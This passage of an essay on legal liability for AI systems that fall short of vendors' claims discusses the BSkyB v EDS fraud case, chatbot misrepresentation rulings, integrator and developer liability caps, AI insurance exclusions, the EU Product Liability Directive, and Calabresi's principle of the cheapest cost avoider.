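Sky's other four fraud claims failed, including one about cost. By Sky's account, the project's cost rose more than fivefold, but EDS had made a proper estimate and had reasonable grounds for it, so the figure was wrong without being a misrepresentation. EDS was liable for fraud only over another badly wrong figure in the same bid, which it had not worked out.

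The contract capped EDS's liability at £30 million. Ramsey assessed the damages for breach of contract at £65.1 million, so the cap would have cut them by more than half. The cap also covered careless misstatements, but not fraud. The entire agreement clause didn't help EDS either, because it replaced earlier statements as terms of the contract but contained no statement that Sky had not relied on them.

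Ramsey compared Sky's position with what would have happened if it had hired PwC. He assumed that PwC would have taken 19 months and about twice the effort it had estimated. EDS accepted that the damages came to at least £270 million. In June 2010 the two sides settled for £318 million including costs, more than ten times the liability cap.

DWW argues that without the perjury the court would probably not have found fraud, and that Sky's executives chose to overlook the problems with a timetable any competent team would have doubted. The perjury clearly helped Sky, but the emails and the evidence from Galloway's colleagues also supported a finding of fraud, so DWW may be overstating the perjury's importance.

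Sky could also afford to sue. It spent about £49 million on the case, according to a later judgment on costs, *BSkyB Limited v HP Enterprise Services UK Limited* (Ramsey, 2010). Ramsey awarded Sky only 85% of its costs because so many of its allegations had failed. An insurer that has lost $760,000 can't afford a case like that and will probably accept whatever the cap allows.

### Refunds, chatbots and recent lawsuits

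Many disputes end with a partial refund. In July 2025 the Australian government published a Deloitte report on the country's welfare compliance system. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law, found references to papers that did not exist, and Fortune (2025) reports that the document also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte apologised and, according to CFO Dive, refunded just over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, or 22%. The department kept a corrected report, which partly justifies refunding only some of the price, but a refund does not cover what a client loses by acting on a bad report.

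When a deployer's system misleads a customer, courts have generally made the deployer pay. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and it told him he could apply for the discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) discusses the ruling's relevance to South African companies.

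Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. Google made a similar argument in a Munich court after its AI-written search summaries falsely linked two publishers to scams. It argued that users know AI makes mistakes and can check the sources. In June 2026 the court held Google liable anyway (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). That case was about false statements to the public, but an AI vendor might use a similar argument against a client that did not check.

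Clients are also suing the companies that supply them. Chaac, which runs 111 Pizza Hut restaurants, sued Pizza Hut in Texas on May 6, 2026, over Dragontail, an AI system that manages kitchens and deliveries. PPC Land reports that Chaac blames Dragontail for destroying more than $100 million in business and enterprise value. Restaurant Business reports that executives at Yum Brands, Pizza Hut's parent company, had praised the system since buying it in 2021. Chaac is suing for breach of its franchise agreement, according to Food On Demand. Pizza Hut had required its franchisees to use Dragontail, so Chaac couldn't choose another system. No court has tested Chaac's account.

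A California law firm is suing the provider of its AI-supported phone system, alleging that the system had persistent problems and that the provider harassed the firm's staff when the firm declined to renew (Berg, 2026, *Calif. Firm Says AI Service Co. Tried To 'Stiff Arm' Biz Renewal*). In July a business owner sued OpenAI for allegedly misrepresenting how reliable ChatGPT is for business and legal advice (Daily Journal, 2026, *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*). That suit may help show how far a developer's advertising can make it liable despite its disclaimers.

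### The integrator's gap

An integrator often promises its client a result while the developer it depends on promises almost nothing. Suppose the integrator that promised our insurer a 1% error rate pays a developer $40,000 a year for the underlying model. The developer supplies the model "as is", makes no promise about insurance claims, and caps its liability at one year's fees.

| Who bears the $760,000 | Integrator's liability capped at its fee | No cap on the integrator |
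|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $460,000 | $0 |
| Integrator | $300,000 | $760,000 |
| Developer | $0 | $0 |

The developer pays nothing because it broke no promise. Even if it had broken one, its cap would limit the integrator's recovery to $40,000. If the integrator earns $60,000 a year in profit from this client, paying the client the full amount allowed under the integrator's own cap would use up five years of that profit. An integrator that uses the same model for ten clients could face ten such claims after a single bad update.

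The developer's disclaimer is easy to defend here. The developer sells a general-purpose model, had never seen the insurer's claims, and received $40,000. The integrator had access to those claims and could have found the true error rate for $2,500, but it promised 1% without testing.

The disclaimer is harder to defend if the developer gave the integrator a slide with a specific accuracy figure or changed the model without notice after the integrator had tested it. An integrator can protect itself by asking for the evidence behind any figure it repeats and for advance notice of model changes. It should also promise its client no more than its own tests support.

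### Insurance and performance guarantees

Integrators traditionally insure themselves against mistakes, but insurers have begun to exclude AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion to general business policies for injury and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion in 2025 that also applies to a company's statements about AI, so a policy with that exclusion might not cover a client's lawsuit over an overclaim. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes insurers, courts and regulators leaving businesses to pay for answers their chatbots invent.

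Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because thousands of companies may use the same model, and one fault could produce claims from all of them at once. Professional liability policies also commonly exclude guarantees that go beyond the ordinary duty of care. If an integrator promises a 1% error rate, its insurer may therefore not cover a failure to meet it.

A few insurers sell cover for AI that performs worse than promised. The reinsurer Munich Re has done so since 2018. Because the insurer has to pay when a system misses its target, it has a reason to examine the vendor's tests. A vendor quoted a high premium can infer that the insurer doubts its performance figure.

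A performance guarantee can show buyers which sellers believe their own figures. Suppose the integrator offers to refund $100 for every error above a 1% error rate. If the true rate is 1%, it will still owe about $1,300 in an average year because of chance variation. If the true rate is 8.6%, it will owe $760,000. An honest seller can therefore afford to make the offer, but a seller that knows it is exaggerating can't, unless it expects to go bankrupt before anyone collects the refunds.

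*Companies may be held liable when AI harms their clients and customers* (Webber and Newkirk, 2026) points out that AI errors are often hard to detect without independent verification. A contract that promises refunds if a system makes too many errors should therefore require checks on a random sample of the system's work and specify who does the checking. If the system processes insurance claims, the contract should also specify the mix of claims, or the insurer could send it only the hardest ones and collect refunds.

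Reuters' *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (2026) reports that the large integrators Tata Consultancy Services, Infosys, Wipro, HCLTech and Cognizant are increasingly tying fees to outcomes instead of hours worked. That gives them a reason to test before promising, but the choice of outcome matters, because an integrator paid for every insurance claim its system closes will care more about closing claims than about paying the right amount.

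### The European Union's new product liability rules

European manufacturers have been liable for defective products without proof of fault since the 1980s, under rules the EU updated in 2024. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an Austrian developer's guide for small firms, explains that a maker can also be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update while it controls the software. According to ActuIA, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, even if the model comes from someone else.

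A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the seller presented it, including its labels and instructions, so an overclaim can help to prove a defect. Suppose a hospital's AI system puts the wrong dose in a discharge letter and a patient falls ill. If the vendor advertised that the system checks every dose, the patient can argue that people were entitled to rely on that. A warning in small print would not necessarily protect the vendor from liability, since a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

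Because the vendor holds most of the evidence, the Directive also lets a court order it to disclose relevant material once an injured person presents a plausible case, with protection for trade secrets. If the vendor refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the defect is likely. Vendors can't use a contract to exclude this liability.

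None of this would help our insurer, because only individuals can claim under the Directive. They can claim only for death, injury, psychological harm, damaged property or lost data, and property and data used only for work don't count. Financial loss alone is excluded too, so a customer whom the system underpaid would have no claim under the Directive. A business whose AI project fails has to rely on its contract and the ordinary law of misrepresentation.

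The Directive also needs national laws to put it into effect. Januschewsky reports that five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not yet submitted its bill to parliament.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by someone's fault in developing or using AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act was enough. The AI Act sets duties for sellers, but it doesn't give a disappointed buyer a general right to compensation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses how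 hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies build one system.

American proposals differ on how much liability AI developers should bear. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective designs, missing warnings and broken express warranties. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would shield developers from many lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, provided the developers publish model cards and specifications. This would reward disclosure, but a patient harmed by a doctor's AI tool is unlikely to have seen the model card. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

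### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should generally fall on whoever can avoid a loss most cheaply. For AI systems, who that is depends on the kind of mistake.

A vendor can measure its product's accuracy far more cheaply than its customers can, because one $5,000 test can serve all of them. The insurer is better placed to know how many of its claims are unusual, and only the insurer can decide to check them. The law firm Loeb, which litigates failed software projects, advises companies to validate a product's AI functions before signing and to test again before launch (Loeb, 2026). A developer that changes its model can warn every customer at almost no cost. Without a warning, each integrator would have to keep retesting to notice the change.

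Under strict liability, the seller would pay for every error, whatever it had promised. The main objection is that buyers would stop taking care. Suppose the vendor has disclosed that its system gets 1% of routine claims and 20% of unusual ones wrong. The insurer's cheapest plan is to have staff check the unusual claims, which brings the total cost of errors and checks to $260,000. If the vendor had to refund every error, the insurer would have no reason to check, and the errors would cost $860,000. The vendor would add that to its price, so the insurer would end up paying $600,000 more than necessary. Courts could reduce the refund when a buyer was careless, but they would then have to decide how much checking is enough. Strict liability makes more sense for patients and other outsiders, who never agreed to the risk and can't check for errors.

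With full freedom of contract, the parties could divide the losses however they liked. Liability caps can be sensible, because an integrator facing unlimited liability would charge more, and a large insurer may absorb the risk more cheaply. The main objection is that an overclaim distorts the bargain. At a 1% error rate, the insurer expected errors to cost $100,000 a year, so a $300,000 cap looked generous. It would probably have refused that cap if it had known errors would cost $860,000.

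Between businesses, making sellers fully liable only for unsupported claims would fit Calabresi's principle better. A seller would pay in full, regardless of any cap, for losses caused by a figure it had no adequate evidence for. The contract would divide losses from honest mistakes, and the buyer would bear losses from ignoring errors it knew about. Because the seller holds the evidence, it should have to produce it. Sky could have won under this rule without proving what Galloway believed, because nobody at EDS had done the planning. The cap would still have limited EDS's liability for its cost estimate, which was wrong but properly made.

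The main objection to this rule is that sellers might stop giving figures. Some would, and their customers would know less. But a seller that has run a $5,000 test can publish the result without fear of unlimited liability, and a large buyer can refuse to sign without a figure. The objection is stronger when the buyers are small firms that accept standard terms online, since they can't negotiate. For them, this rule would work only if sellers also had a duty to test and disclose.

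Buyers with some bargaining power can adopt the rule now. The insurer could ask for a clause that lifts the cap for any accuracy figure in the sales material unless the seller can produce a suitable test dated before the contract. An integrator that has tested its system loses little by agreeing. If the integrator refuses, the insurer has good reason to spend $2,500 on its own test before signing.
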